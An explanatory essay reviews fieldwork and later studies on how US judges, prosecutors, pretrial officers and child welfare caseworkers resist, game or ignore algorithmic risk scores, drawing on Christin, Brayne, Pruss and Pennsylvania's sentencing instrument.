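# How judges, prosecutors and caseworkers resist or repurpose risk scores: the evidence from fieldwork

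## Risk scores, the staff who receive them and how fieldworkers study both

A risk score is a number or label that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or the maltreatment of a child. Criminal courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail, what sentence to impose and how closely to supervise someone afterwards. Child welfare agencies use them to choose which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate and which families to help. The procedure that turns facts about a person into a score is called a risk assessment instrument, and it may be a paper checklist or a statistical model that runs on a county's databases. An official usually receives the score and makes the decision, and researchers have gone into courtrooms and agency offices to find out what officials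 do with it.

### From recorded facts to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to estimate three separate chances: that the person will miss a hearing, that police will arrest the person again before trial, and that the new arrest will be for violence. The full point tables are publicly available in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts adopt the instrument. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), 37 of the state's 58 counties use it or are moving to it.

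In an invented example that uses real point values, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime), and he missed a court date last year.

| Recorded fact | Points towards missing court | Points towards a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
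| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the 1 to 6 scale | 4 | 5 |

The violence estimate is a flag, either present or absent. His pending charge and earlier conviction give him two points on that scale, and the flag appears only at four.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the scores don't indicate whether to release or detain someone. Local officials draw up a separate table, called a release conditions matrix, that links scores to conditions. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, for instance, a grid combines the two scores into a risk level, or band, and a violence flag raises the level by one. Suppose the invented man's county puts a 4 and a 5 in a band that calls for release with a weekly telephone call to a court employee. This is the recommendation,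 the action that an instrument or its accompanying table suggests for a given score. The judge may accept it, drop the telephone calls, set bail that the man cannot pay, or hold him. Any departure from the recommendation is an override, whether or not anyone records it as one.

People can alter this process at five stages. The first is data entry, where a single mistake can matter a good deal. If a clerk overlooks the pending charge, the man's total for a new arrest drops from seven points to four, and his score from 5 to 3. (His score for missing court stays at 4, because three points and four points convert to the same score.) Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), staff must use an automated system, never adding up the points by hand, and each report must show all nine facts and the three scores. These rules guard against bad arithmetic and let a defence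 lawyer spot a wrong entry, but they cannot fill gaps in the underlying court records.

Someone then passes the score to the judge, perhaps with a recommendation or a warning. The judge may read it, skim it or leave it in the file before making a decision. The judge then gives reasons, which may or may not mention the score, whatever part it played. The reading step is hard to study because it leaves no trace. Even with the court's complete data, a statistician cannot tell whether a judge weighed the score and disagreed with it or never looked at it.

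Child welfare forms often give the staff who fill them in more discretion, since many of the "facts" are judgements. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 US states have adopted. Caseworkers use it to rate factors such as a parent's stress, nurturance and cooperation with the agency. When the researchers built a statistical model of overall risk from these ratings, cooperation had the largest odds ratio, about 1.5, meaning that each step up in that rating went with roughly 50 per cent higher odds of a higher-risk classification. Because the cooperation rating can reflect a caseworker's personal impression, a parent who gets on badly with the caseworker may look more dangerous on the form. The figure does not prove that caseworkers punish uncooperative parents, since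 such parents may also pose more risk.

### Who does what

After an arrest, police take the person to the county jail. In California, according to the Judicial Council of California, the sheriff may release the person on a signed promise to appear, or the person may post bail. Everyone else waits for a judge, usually for no more than two court days. At a short pretrial hearing, the judge decides whether the person waits for trial in jail or outside, and on what conditions. The prosecutor can argue for detention or strict conditions, and the defence lawyer argues for release.

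The score usually comes from a pretrial officer, a court or county employee who gathers facts about the arrested person, computes the score and reports to the judge. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025) lists these officers' duties under state law: they interview and investigate people in jail, present a report with recommendations, supervise those whom the judge releases under supervision, and ask for an arrest order when someone breaks the conditions of release and poses a risk. An agency may therefore have to supervise someone whose release it recommended.

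Probation officers mainly supervise people after conviction, and in many courts they also write the background report that a judge reads before sentencing. Their work can overlap with that of pretrial officers. In Virginia, all but one of the 35 pretrial agencies are part of local probation agencies, and some officers there are sworn in for both roles. In Washington, DC, by contrast, a dedicated body, the Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia, assesses every arrested person due to appear in court.

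Some decisions happen outside the courtroom. Thirty-five California courts let judges consider a case before the first hearing, and in 19 of them software sends the risk report straight to the court as soon as it is complete. A judge in one of those 19 courts can read a score at night, before either lawyer has spoken.

In a child welfare agency, a case begins when a call screener takes a telephone report from a teacher, neighbour or doctor. The screener looks at the family's history with the agency and decides whether anyone will investigate. If so, a caseworker visits the home, interviews the parents and others who know the family, and records the findings both as ratings on a risk form and as case notes. A supervisor oversees the work and may have to approve important decisions. Any of these staff may receive a risk score. Some models score the incoming call, while others alert a supervisor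 to an open case.

Most of these scores are advisory. The judge makes the final decision on release, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research tells courts that this decision must follow from the law and all the evidence. Jason Baron, an economist who studies predictive models, made a similar point about child welfare in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* (December 2025). He said a high score should make the worker and supervisor pay particular attention to a family, but is not an instruction to remove a child.

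Officials can depart from advisory risk scores, and some do so far more often than others. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which a pretrial instrument recommended release. Fifteen per cent of judges followed the recommendation less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the instrument did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, former occupation and district also helped predict how often they followed the recommendation, but half of the variation between judges was not explained by anything the researchers measured.

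### What reformers wanted, and why it depends on staff

Virginia's programme was a response to crowded jails. A state commission found in 1989 that half the people in them were waiting for trial or sentence, and recommended pretrial agencies and a risk assessment instrument so that judges could release more people, sooner and safely. California's legislature wanted detention to depend on risk instead of on whether a person could afford bail. When Thurston County, in Washington State, launched the Public Safety Assessment, its stated aims included reducing bias and detaining only people who endanger public safety.

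Child welfare agencies took up risk forms in the 1980s for related reasons. According to Saxena and colleagues, they wanted to reduce bias and make workers' decisions more alike. Consistency is still the first selling point. Evident Change, the non-profit behind a widely used set of forms, promises more consistent workers and more objective assessments in its *SDM Combined Assessment Procedure Manual* (2026), with decisions guided by the facts of the case rather than individual judgement alone.

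Each of these hopes depends on someone acting on the score. Anwar and colleagues conclude that pretrial instruments have done little to reduce detention or money bail because judges often disregard the recommendations. In their data, the most compliant judges released more than three times as many defendants as the least compliant, with no difference in reoffending between the two groups of defendants. If that is right, judges could have achieved much of what reformers wanted by following the recommendations more often.

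The political scientist Michael Lipsky called officials in this position street-level bureaucrats. They are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court staff, who deal directly with people and whose daily choices amount to policy. They have discretion, meaning room to choose among lawful decisions. They are trained to respond to each person individually, but they have so many cases that they must deal with people in bulk. They therefore develop routines and shortcuts that let them get through the day while still believing that they do the job decently. Lipsky argued that these routines are the policy the public experiences. A legislature can require a risk score for every defendant, but the score's effect depends on how the pretrial officer and the judge habitually use it.

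On Lipsky's account, an overloaded official might welcome a score as a shortcut, or might treat the form as one more demand to satisfy with as little effort as possible. California counties that chose the Public Safety Assessment said that it needs no interview and saves staff time. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, a 2017 survey with answers from 43 states, found the opposite reaction. At every stage from arrest to parole, respondents worried more about personnel problems than about money, technology or law. Some reported that staff disliked the time the forms took and believed they could reach the same conclusions from the file and their own experience. Others said that staff who saw no value in the assessments put no real effort into them. These reports are second-hand, since the survey went to officials and researchers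 who knew about the instruments, not to the staff themselves. They do suggest that a plain dislike of taking advice from a formula, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is only one of several possible explanations for resistance. Scholars of organisations would look first for decoupling, a gap between the official procedure and what staff do in practice.

### How widely courts and agencies use scores

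Risk scores are now routine in American pretrial work. All 58 California courts use them, and pretrial programmes there produced 191,381 risk reports between July 2024 and June 2025. Virginia's agencies completed 42,270 pretrial investigations in the 2025 fiscal year and served 124 of the state's 133 cities and counties. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the Public Safety Assessment statewide. These figures don't measure how often a score changed a decision.

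Child welfare agencies are at an earlier stage in using statistical models. Most still rely on forms that workers complete by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a federal brief from the Administration for Children and Families. StateScoop reported that only a handful of state and local agencies had adopted predictive models, which draw on existing records and need no form. Of 21 agencies at a federal meeting, only those from California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties that used them. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found predictive tools in use in at least 11 states, but the two counts used different methods, so the difference does not show a decline.

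The federal government wants wider use of predictive analytics in child welfare, and in May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families offered states, territories and tribes money for pilots (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). In a March brief, the agency dismissed hand-completed forms as having minimal predictive accuracy, while Evident Change maintains that its own form-based assessment classifies families accurately. Both have an interest in promoting their own approach, and a caseworker who hears both claims has some reason to doubt risk scores in general.

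### What fieldwork can and cannot see

Since court data cannot show whether a judge read the score, researchers have turned to four methods, often in combination.

Courtroom observation means sitting through hearings and noting what people say and do. Observers can learn whether anyone mentions the score, who raises it, and whether it comes up more when it favors one side, but they cannot see a judge's private reasoning or decisions made at home on a screen. Shadowing means following one worker through ordinary shifts. It is slower and needs more trust, but it can show the order of events, such as whether a caseworker fills in the risk form before or after deciding what to do. With both methods, people may behave differently, and perhaps better, in front of a visitor.

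Interviews are the best way to learn what officials think a score is for and why they distrust it. They also suit questions about an organisation's history and resources. *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption*, a qualitative study of seven US counties, combined interviews with records of how each county had introduced the Public Safety Assessment. It found that counties with an existing pretrial service generally adopted the assessment more readily and met fewer obstacles. People in those counties were well placed to know this, but it is harder to learn from interviews whether a particular judge looked at the score on a given day.

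Document analysis compares what staff wrote in different places. Saxena and colleagues compared risk-form ratings with case notes in data from 2,000 Washington State cases. In 31.5 per cent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the same caseworkers had marked that item "no risk" on the form; for economic hardship the figure was 27 per cent. The files show the mismatch but not its cause. The researchers suggest that the form's categories may have fitted the family badly, the risk may have changed during the investigation, or the caseworker may have written the notes later from memory.

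Readers can't always tell from the word "ethnographic" which of these methods a finding rests on. The word suggests months of observation, but several studies of risk scores that carry the label rely mainly on interviews, supplemented by some observation. Interviews record what people say they do. A judge who tells a researcher that the score makes no difference may be describing a habit or defending the independence of the bench, and a judge who claims to consider every score may be reciting court policy. Officials who agree to an interview may also hold stronger views than those who decline. A judge's stated reason for distrusting a score is still evidence of how judges justify themselves, even when it is poor evidence of what happened at the hearing.

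## A criminal court where judges and prosecutors kept scores at a distance

In 2015 and 2016 the sociologist Angèle Christin interviewed people in American criminal courts about how they used risk scores. *Algorithms in practice* (2017) reports that many judges did not do what the software suggested. Both supporters and critics of the scores had tended to assume that judges would. Supporters expected more objective decisions, and critics expected judges to absorb whatever bias the software contained. Christin then worked with Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who had followed police officers in Los Angeles. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) compared a midsized criminal court with a large urban police department and argued that predictive software moves discretion to places where fewer people can see it, rather than removing it.

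### The courts, the tools and the people interviewed

According to Undark's *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice*, Christin chose three American courts at random, one in California, one on the East Coast and one in the South. She interviewed 22 judges, attorneys, probation officers, clerks and developers of the technology. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) also mentions a fourth court, in France.

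Spread evenly over three courts and five occupations, the 22 interviews would come to only one or two people per occupation in each court. Interviews on this scale can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is, even within the three courts. The random choice of courts helps a little, because it removes the suspicion that Christin looked for places where the tools had failed.

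Brayne and Christin found several risk assessment instruments in the court, along with case management software. Such instruments often drew on social and demographic facts as well as criminal history, and some came from for-profit companies. Unlike the Public Safety Assessment, which has published point tables, most court instruments at the time were proprietary, and defendants and their lawyers could not inspect them.

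Undark reports that some judges and prosecutors followed the recommendations closely while others ignored them. Those who followed them are easy to overlook because the research became well known for the resistance it found.

The judges Christin spoke to preferred to rely on their own experience and discretion. In some courts, defendants' files included printouts of the software's results, and one prosecutor said of them, "I didn't put much stock in it." A former prosecutor objected to the facts that went into the scores.

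A judge's indifference to a score matters more than a prosecutor's, because the judge makes the decision the score is supposed to inform. If the judge ignores it, it has no effect on the case unless someone else brings it up. A prosecutor who ignores it can still argue from the charge and the criminal record, as prosecutors did before scores existed. The two prosecutors' remarks are therefore good evidence of what some prosecutors thought of the tools, but only weak evidence about whether the tools changed anyone's release or sentence.

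### Decoupling, and four ways to bring it about

Christin calls what she saw decoupling, a sociological term for a gap between official procedure and daily practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal procedures partly to look legitimate, then keep those procedures from interfering with the work. Christin uses the term for the gap between the effects managers intend an algorithm to have and its actual effects. Managers and executives in her study liked to describe their organisations as modern, rational and "data-driven", while the people under them often carried on as before.

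In a court, this gap is between what reformers promised the instrument would do and what routinely happens in the courtroom. It need not involve breaking any rules, since a judge may lawfully disregard an advisory score.

*Algorithms in practice* lists three ways staff limit an algorithm's effect on their work: foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. The article with Brayne also lists foot-dragging and adds data obfuscation.

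Foot-dragging means complying with a tool as slowly or as little as possible without openly refusing it. The court's handling of the printed pages in the defendant's file comes close to this. Somebody had entered the facts, run the software and filed the printed result, so on paper the court was using the tool, but the prosecutor gave the pages little weight. Whether this counts as foot-dragging depends on whether the prosecutor read them, which is unclear from the remark. A prosecutor who read the pages, compared them with the rest of the file and found them unhelpful was using an advisory tool as intended, whereas one who never read them let the procedure run without taking part in it.

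Gaming means manipulating a score instead of changing what it is supposed to measure. In a court it usually takes the form of strategic data entry, in which someone chooses or changes the facts entered into an instrument to get the score they want. In the earlier invented example, the 21-year-old shoplifter's score for a new arrest falls from 5 to 3 if nobody enters his pending charge. An officer who leaves the charge out because the young man seems harmless has gamed the instrument, while a clerk who overlooks it has made a mistake. The staff who fill in the form are best placed to game it. Judges and prosecutors normally see only the result, so gaming and foot-dragging are likely to be the habits of different people in the same court.

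Open critique is the most straightforward of these practices. The former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors," and said that a tool's output is only as good as its input, which was "controversial". The complaint about inputs is serious, since arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. The preference for behaviour is harder to assess, because criminal history, a main input to these scores, is also a record of behaviour, or at least of how police and courts interpreted it. Perhaps the former prosecutor wanted the details of what a defendant did in the case at hand, which a point scale leaves out.

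Data obfuscation means withholding or blurring information so that nobody can make much use of it. Someone who games an instrument wants a particular score, while someone who obfuscates wants there to be no reliable record. The clearest example comes from Brayne's police fieldwork. Los Angeles patrol cars carried devices that reported their location, but the devices stayed off because the officers' union resisted them. Brayne told Undark that officers did not want a sergeant to know they had spent 20 minutes in a Starbucks. The department later switched the devices on, at least in its central bureau.

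Brayne and Christin report foot-dragging and data obfuscation in both the court and the police department. Judges seem to have little reason to obfuscate data, since they can ignore a score without consequence. Probation officers and clerks have more reason to, because they enter the data and have supervisors who might read it.

### Fear for one's skill, fear of being watched, distrust of the product

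Brayne and Christin trace the resentment to two fears. One is deskilling, in which software would take over the part of the job that calls for judgement and experience would count for less. The other is that managers will use the new data to monitor the staff who produce it.

The judges' preference for their own experience fits the deskilling account, but it fits other explanations equally well. A judge may rely on experience out of confidence, without seeing a nine-item checklist as a threat. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss rejects the deskilling account for Pennsylvania, where even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised the state's sentencing instrument.

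Judges can have reason to fear monitoring, as patrol and probation officers plausibly do, even though judges have no manager in the ordinary sense. Once a court stores every recommendation with the judge's decision, an outsider can rank its judges by how often they follow the recommendations, as Anwar and colleagues later did. A judge who dislikes that prospect has a reason to resent the instrument, however accurate it is.

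The third reason is that many people in criminal justice doubted the reliability of tools made by for-profit companies, according to Stanford News. This doubt is reasonable when the formula is a trade secret, because a judge cannot tell whether the software has counted something twice or counted something the judge has already weighed.

None of these reasons predicts the direction in which judges will depart from a score. A judge who feared deskilling or distrusted the vendor should disregard high scores as readily as low ones. Yet analysts at Upturn, a non-profit in Washington, told Undark that judges often detain people despite low scores. The economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson offered an explanation that does predict a direction. Most judges face election, and releasing someone who then commits a crime may hurt a judge politically, while detaining someone needlessly probably won't.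 All of these motives can be present in the same court, but if most departures are towards detention, professional pride can't fully explain them.

Christin found much the same habits in five newsrooms in Paris and New York, where some writers avoided the software that counted their readers. Reporters do not jail anyone or face re-election, so the similarity gives some support to the idea that people in skilled occupations resist being measured, whatever their work.

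### Officers under orders and lawyers left alone

Brayne (2017) wrote about the police side of the comparison before the joint article. She spent long periods between 2013 and 2015 shadowing Los Angeles officers, in the precinct and on patrol, and carried out 75 interviews. This is much more evidence than the court interviews provide.

The department used a commercial program called PredPol, which used records of past crimes to forecast which small areas had a higher risk, so that commanders could send patrols there. Operation Laser, which relied partly on software from the company Palantir, also ranked individuals. It gave people points for things like earlier arrests, and those with the most points went to the top of a list of "chronic offenders".

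Brayne had expected officers to welcome all this because she thought information would give them power. She found that they did not always collect the data they were supposed to, because cameras and location devices could also be used to monitor them. A sergeant can use a location device to see where a car stopped and whether it went to the area the software chose.

Brayne and Christin found that police officers were under more direct pressure to use the predictions than legal professionals, who could ignore them without consequences. They relate this to the structure of the two organisations. In a police department, each rank answers to the next. Judges answer to higher courts on points of law, but nobody supervises how they read a file.

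The contrast suggests that resentment was similar in both places, and that whether people expressed it or hid it depended on how closely they were supervised. An officer who openly refused to patrol a predicted area would risk discipline, so officers have an incentive to appear to comply while recording little. The prosecutor who gave no weight to the printed pages could say so to a visiting sociologist without consequence.

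That account is plausible, but comparing two cases can't isolate the effect of supervision, because the police department and the court also differed in their tools, their legal duties and the researcher who studied them. A comparison within one courthouse would be a better test. Probation officers, unlike judges, have supervisors, but both groups deal with the same instrument and the same defendants. If supervision drives people to resist quietly, probation officers should behave more like the patrol officers than judges do.

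The police half of the comparison is now partly out of date. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020. Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021. But the same work reports that more police departments than ever were using some kind of data-driven method.

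### Whether discretion moved

Brayne and Christin's best-known claim is that predictive technologies displace discretion instead of replacing it. Fieldwork shows that staff still make choices after the arrival of a formula that was supposed to replace gut feeling. Some of those choices are now about what to record, how to classify it and whether to read the result, and few outsiders examine them. Christin told Undark that the technology gives the impression of having curbed discretionary power, when usually the power has only moved somewhere "that may be less visible".

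Operation Laser illustrates the claim. The programme originally added points for every police contact as well as for arrests. Suppose two men have the same record, and an officer happens to stop one of them on the street. That man gains points and moves up the list. Other officers working from the list look out for him and stop him again, which adds more points although he has committed no new crime. His ranking began with one officer's choice about whom to stop, though to a commander it looks like a calculation. The department's deputy chief, Dennis Kato, said the system had turned out to be subjective, with no consistency about what counted as a "quality" contact, and that contacts would no longer earn points.

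The court evidence fits less well with the claim that risk scores displace discretion, which requires someone to lose discretion in one place and someone else to gain it in another. A judge who ignores a score loses none, and decides in the same hearing, in front of the same two lawyers, on the same grounds as before the software arrived. In such a courtroom, the score has neither replaced nor displaced discretion.

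Displacement is more likely in the courtrooms that get less attention, where judges or prosecutors followed the recommendations closely. Earlier choices matter there, including which facts a probation officer enters, which instrument the county buys and how many points its developers give to a defendant's age. A defence lawyer will find it much harder to challenge a choice a developer made years before than to argue with a judge at a hearing. The claim therefore applies best to officials who complied, although Brayne and Christin present it together with their evidence of resistance. Interviews with 22 people after adoption can make the claim plausible, but to demonstrate it a researcher would have to follow the same cases from data entry to decision, ideally in a court that had only just adopted its instrument.

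A weaker version of the claim still holds in courts that ignored their scores. When a risk score is in the file, a reporter or an appeal lawyer may assume that it guided the decision. Discretion remains with the judge, but it has become harder for others to recognise.

Brayne's later work on the Los Angeles police also suggests that "displacement" is too simple a word for what happens to discretion. According to a review of her book *Predict and Surveil* on the LSE Impact Blog (2020), she describes the "whole chain" of the department's use of technology as "mired in discretionary choices". If people exercise judgement at every step, from the stop on the street to the use of the finished list, then software has given them more occasions to do so as well as new places to do it.

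### What later research added

Experiments and court records have since provided figures that the interviews could not. In the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment instrument, researchers randomly selected the cases in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that the trial covered 1,891 cases and found no effect. It concludes that such instruments have a very modest impact at most, and that judges show no sign of relying on them as a shortcut.

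The trial's null result is consistent with what Christin describes, but it doesn't confirm her explanation, because the result would be the same whether judges never looked at the scores or read them carefully and found that they matched what they already thought.

Something similar happened in Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. According to Undark's account of Stevenson's research, the share of people detained before trial dropped by only four percentage points and later drifted back up. Slightly more people missed court, and arrests before trial stayed the same. The later rise in detention suggests that judges paid some attention to the scores at first and then returned to their old habits. Fieldwork in the first year might therefore have found different behavior than fieldwork in the fifth.

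Risk scores did affect sentences in Virginia, where Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied their introduction in sentencing for felonies, the more serious crimes. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), they found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges consistently departed from the scores by being lenient to young defendants rated as high risk, and they used the scores less over time. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, even though it raises the instrument's risk score, so this leniency has little to do with deskilling or fear of managers.

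Later fieldwork has looked more closely at pretrial officers and judges. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) classified the ways pretrial officers override their instruments, which bears directly on whether the staff who prepare the scores have the discretion. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) studied judges and focused on legitimacy rather than skill, since a judge who relies on a score that misstates someone's risk may lose standing along with the tool.

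Robson (2024) argues in *Risk Roulette* that many accounts of how judges use these tools explain compliance by personal traits, such as attitudes to technology, and leave out the laws, policies and procedures that determine what a judge can do with a score. This criticism applies less to Brayne and Christin than to most, because they explain the difference between police and courts by organisation rather than personality. But their finding that lawyers could ignore predictions "without consequences" depends on local rules. The judges Christin met might have behaved differently in a court that required written reasons for every override.

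## Pennsylvania judges and a sentencing instrument they did not use

Since July 2020, criminal courts across Pennsylvania have had a risk assessment instrument for sentencing. Dasha Pruss, then at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed 15 of the state's judges about it for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that almost none used it. Many told her they hadn't looked at it, and several didn't know where to find it.

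### Eighteen points and two words on a form

The instrument estimates how likely a person is to be arrested within three years for a new crime and then convicted of it. It covers felonies and misdemeanours, except where drunk driving is the main offence. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, built it from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. The Commission selected seven factors associated with reoffending: age, gender, number of earlier convictions, type of earlier offences, type of current offence, multiple current convictions, and any juvenile record.

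The instrument assigns points for each fact about a person. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, someone over 49 gets none, and being male adds one point. The total ranges from 0 to 18 and falls into one of three bands. The limits and sizes of the bands come from the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*.

| Total points | Band | Share of offenders | What the judge's form shows |
|---|---|---|---|
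| 0 to 4 | Low risk | about 18% | "Additional Information" |
| 5 to 11 | Typical risk | about 78% | "NA" |
| 12 to 18 | High risk | about 4% | "Additional Information" |

Once court staff have entered the offences, the state's sentencing software adds up the points and prints the notation on a form that judges already receive at sentencing. The judge does not see the total or the band. The two-word notation is the same for a 55-year-old woman with two points and a man with fifteen.

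By the Code's percentages, 18 of every 22 people with the notation are low risk, so a judge who took it as a sign of high risk would be wrong about four times in five. But for defendants under 21 the notation can only mean high risk, because the five points they get for age already put them above the low band. A judge would have to know the point table to work this out.

The notation is meant to encourage judges to order a pre-sentence investigation report, which describes the circumstances of the offence and the defendant's character. A Pennsylvania judge may order one at any time, and must give a reason for not doing so if the defendant could be sentenced to a year or more in custody, is under 21, or is a first-time offender. The Commission found that judges ordered reports in fewer than a third of cases, that the rate varied by county, and that the reports rarely covered possible causes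 of a person's offending, such as addiction.

The Commission hoped that better reports would help judges pick out people for alternatives to an ordinary sentence. A low-risk person with few other problems might need little or no supervision, while a high-risk person with an addiction might do best in a programme that combines close supervision with treatment, so the notation appears at both ends of the scale. But this works only if the judge notices the notation and orders a report, the report contains something the judge did not know, and the new information changes the sentence.

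### How the score disappeared from view

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the instrument in 2010, when the prison population was rising and lawmakers wanted alternatives to prison for people who posed little threat. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published five versions between April 2015 and July 2019. Its April 2018 proposal would have required judges to consider a risk summary for people convicted of felonies after a trial or an open plea (a guilty plea with no agreed sentence). The summary would have listed the facts behind the score, the reoffending rates for each score and the person's risk category.

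At public hearings between 2017 and 2019, the Commission received more than 100 testimonies, nearly all of them hostile to the instrument. Community groups and academics argued that it would reproduce racial bias, while the association of county probation chiefs objected to the extra work for already overworked departments. Nyssa Taylor, writing for the ACLU of Pennsylvania, called on the legislature to repeal the mandate. Nobody had publicly supported a risk score at sentencing, but Commission staff told Pruss that the law left them no choice.

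The Commission removed the most disputed parts of the instrument over successive drafts. It changed the outcome to predict from rearrest to reconviction, because witnesses had argued that racial profiling by police distorts arrest records. It also asked master's students at Carnegie Mellon University to review the instrument. The students found that 48 per cent of the people it rated high risk did not reoffend, while only 16 per cent of those it rated low risk did. They advised the Commission to keep the low-risk rating and drop the high-risk one.

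The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing replied in its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) that the students had measured only one kind of accuracy. In a table of people rated either low or high, 11,947 of the 22,914 rated high reoffended, which is 52 per cent. Altogether, 15,454 people in the table reoffended, so the instrument had rated 77 per cent of them high. Both figures are correct, but the students' is more useful at a sentencing hearing, because a judge knows the rating and has to guess the outcome. The Commission kept the high-risk band but raised its threshold from 10 points to 12, which cut the band from about 16 per cent of offenders to under 5 per cent. It also abandoned a separate scale for crimes against a person, which had produced too many false alarms.

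The change that mattered most to judges came from the Pennsylvania Bar Association. Its delegates voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the instrument, but the association also suggested that, if the aim was to get more reports to judges, judges did not need to see a risk score. Probation offices could prepare reports on their own initiative, and a rule could forbid the lawyers to disclose the score.

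The Commission hid the score. It let judges decide whether to order a report, and only encouraged courts to set up procedures for preparing reports. I think leaving this to judges made the design much less effective, because it then depended on their habits, which the bar association's scheme would have bypassed.

 

The July 2019 draft would have named a specific kind of report on the form, one covering a person's needs as well as risk, but the final wording calls only for "additional information."

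Todd Stephens, a state representative and the Commission's vice-chair, defended the plan at a hearing that August. He said the state could not assess every defendant in depth, and the next best thing was to identify those who would benefit from a lighter sentence or extra supervision (WITF, *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms*, 2019). In September the Commission approved the instrument by seven votes to two (Associated Press, *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019). The Commission had estimated that its July proposal would call for about 9,750 assessments a year, but probation departments got no extra money to carry them out.

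### Fifteen judges out of 86

Pruss approached 86 judges and 15 agreed to talk, a response rate of 17 per cent. Five sat in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and two each in Delaware, Dauphin and York counties. The median interview lasted 50 minutes. She also spoke to three probation officers and four current or former members of the Commission's staff. That makes 22 people, but the paper's abstract gives 23 and the paper does not explain the difference.

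Two paid consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, one of whom had been in prison, helped to shape the questions. Pruss visited the Philadelphia and Allegheny courthouses and reviewed the public testimony and recordings of Commission meetings. She says in the paper that she has campaigned against this kind of technology. Her views may have influenced what she heard, but she found that judges did not rely on the instrument, while campaigners had mostly warned that they would.

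Only two judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Pruss was hearing the same answers by her third interview in the larger counties, and she kept hearing them in the smaller counties, which had different politics and habits of ordering reports.

Because the response rate was so low, the findings could be skewed if the judges who refused differed from those who took part. Pruss argues that people who agree to discuss a risk instrument probably know more about such tools than their colleagues do, so non-use should be at least as common among the rest. Some judges did decline because they knew nothing about the instrument, which supports her argument. The self-reports are also more credible than usual, because several judges were ashamed of their ignorance and had no obvious reason to invent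 it. The sample is much better evidence that non-use was common than of how common each reason for it was across the state.

### Why they ignored it

Most often, judges saw no use for the instrument. Some ordered reports in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never, and none wanted to change that practice. Nearly half thought the reports unhelpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, a report contains facts that a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. Five judges called the instrument "useless" or "worthless". More than half wanted other information, such as which sentences reduce reoffending or how the software reached its result. One wanted the form to show high, moderate or low risk, labels the Commission had removed to satisfy its critics.

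Many judges had also never noticed the notation or did not understand it. One had wondered whether the information would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. Another judge did not believe the county had such an instrument and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. All but two judges were mistaken about some aspect of it, believing for instance that it displayed a score or that they had to do something to generate the result.

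The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* provided for six months of training from January 2020, but Commission staff said the pandemic derailed it. More training might not have helped much. One judge spoke to Pruss while logged in to a judicial education session in the background. The term "foot-dragging" doesn't quite fit here, because it implies that people know what they are avoiding.

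Judges tended to raise objections of principle later, when Pruss asked about their concerns. About half feared that a formula would make them overlook the individual defendant. This objection doesn't fit the instrument well, because its notation only suggests finding out more about the defendant. The judges were probably thinking of risk scores in general. Pruss's consultants had raised the same fear while she was planning the study, and she added questions about judges' concerns and the personal factors they consider, so her questions may have prompted some of the agreement.

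Judges also worried about bias, though less uniformly. Two thought it unfair to count youth as a risk factor, because police are more likely to stop members of minorities when they are young. Others accepted that the instrument was biased but thought people were more biased. The Commission says in the Pennsylvania Code that the instrument is similarly accurate across races and that any difference favours Black defendants, because it slightly underestimates their risk. But that comparison measures reoffending by convictions. If policing and the courts make Black people more likely to be convicted for the same conduct, the comparison cannot show that the instrument treats them fairly.

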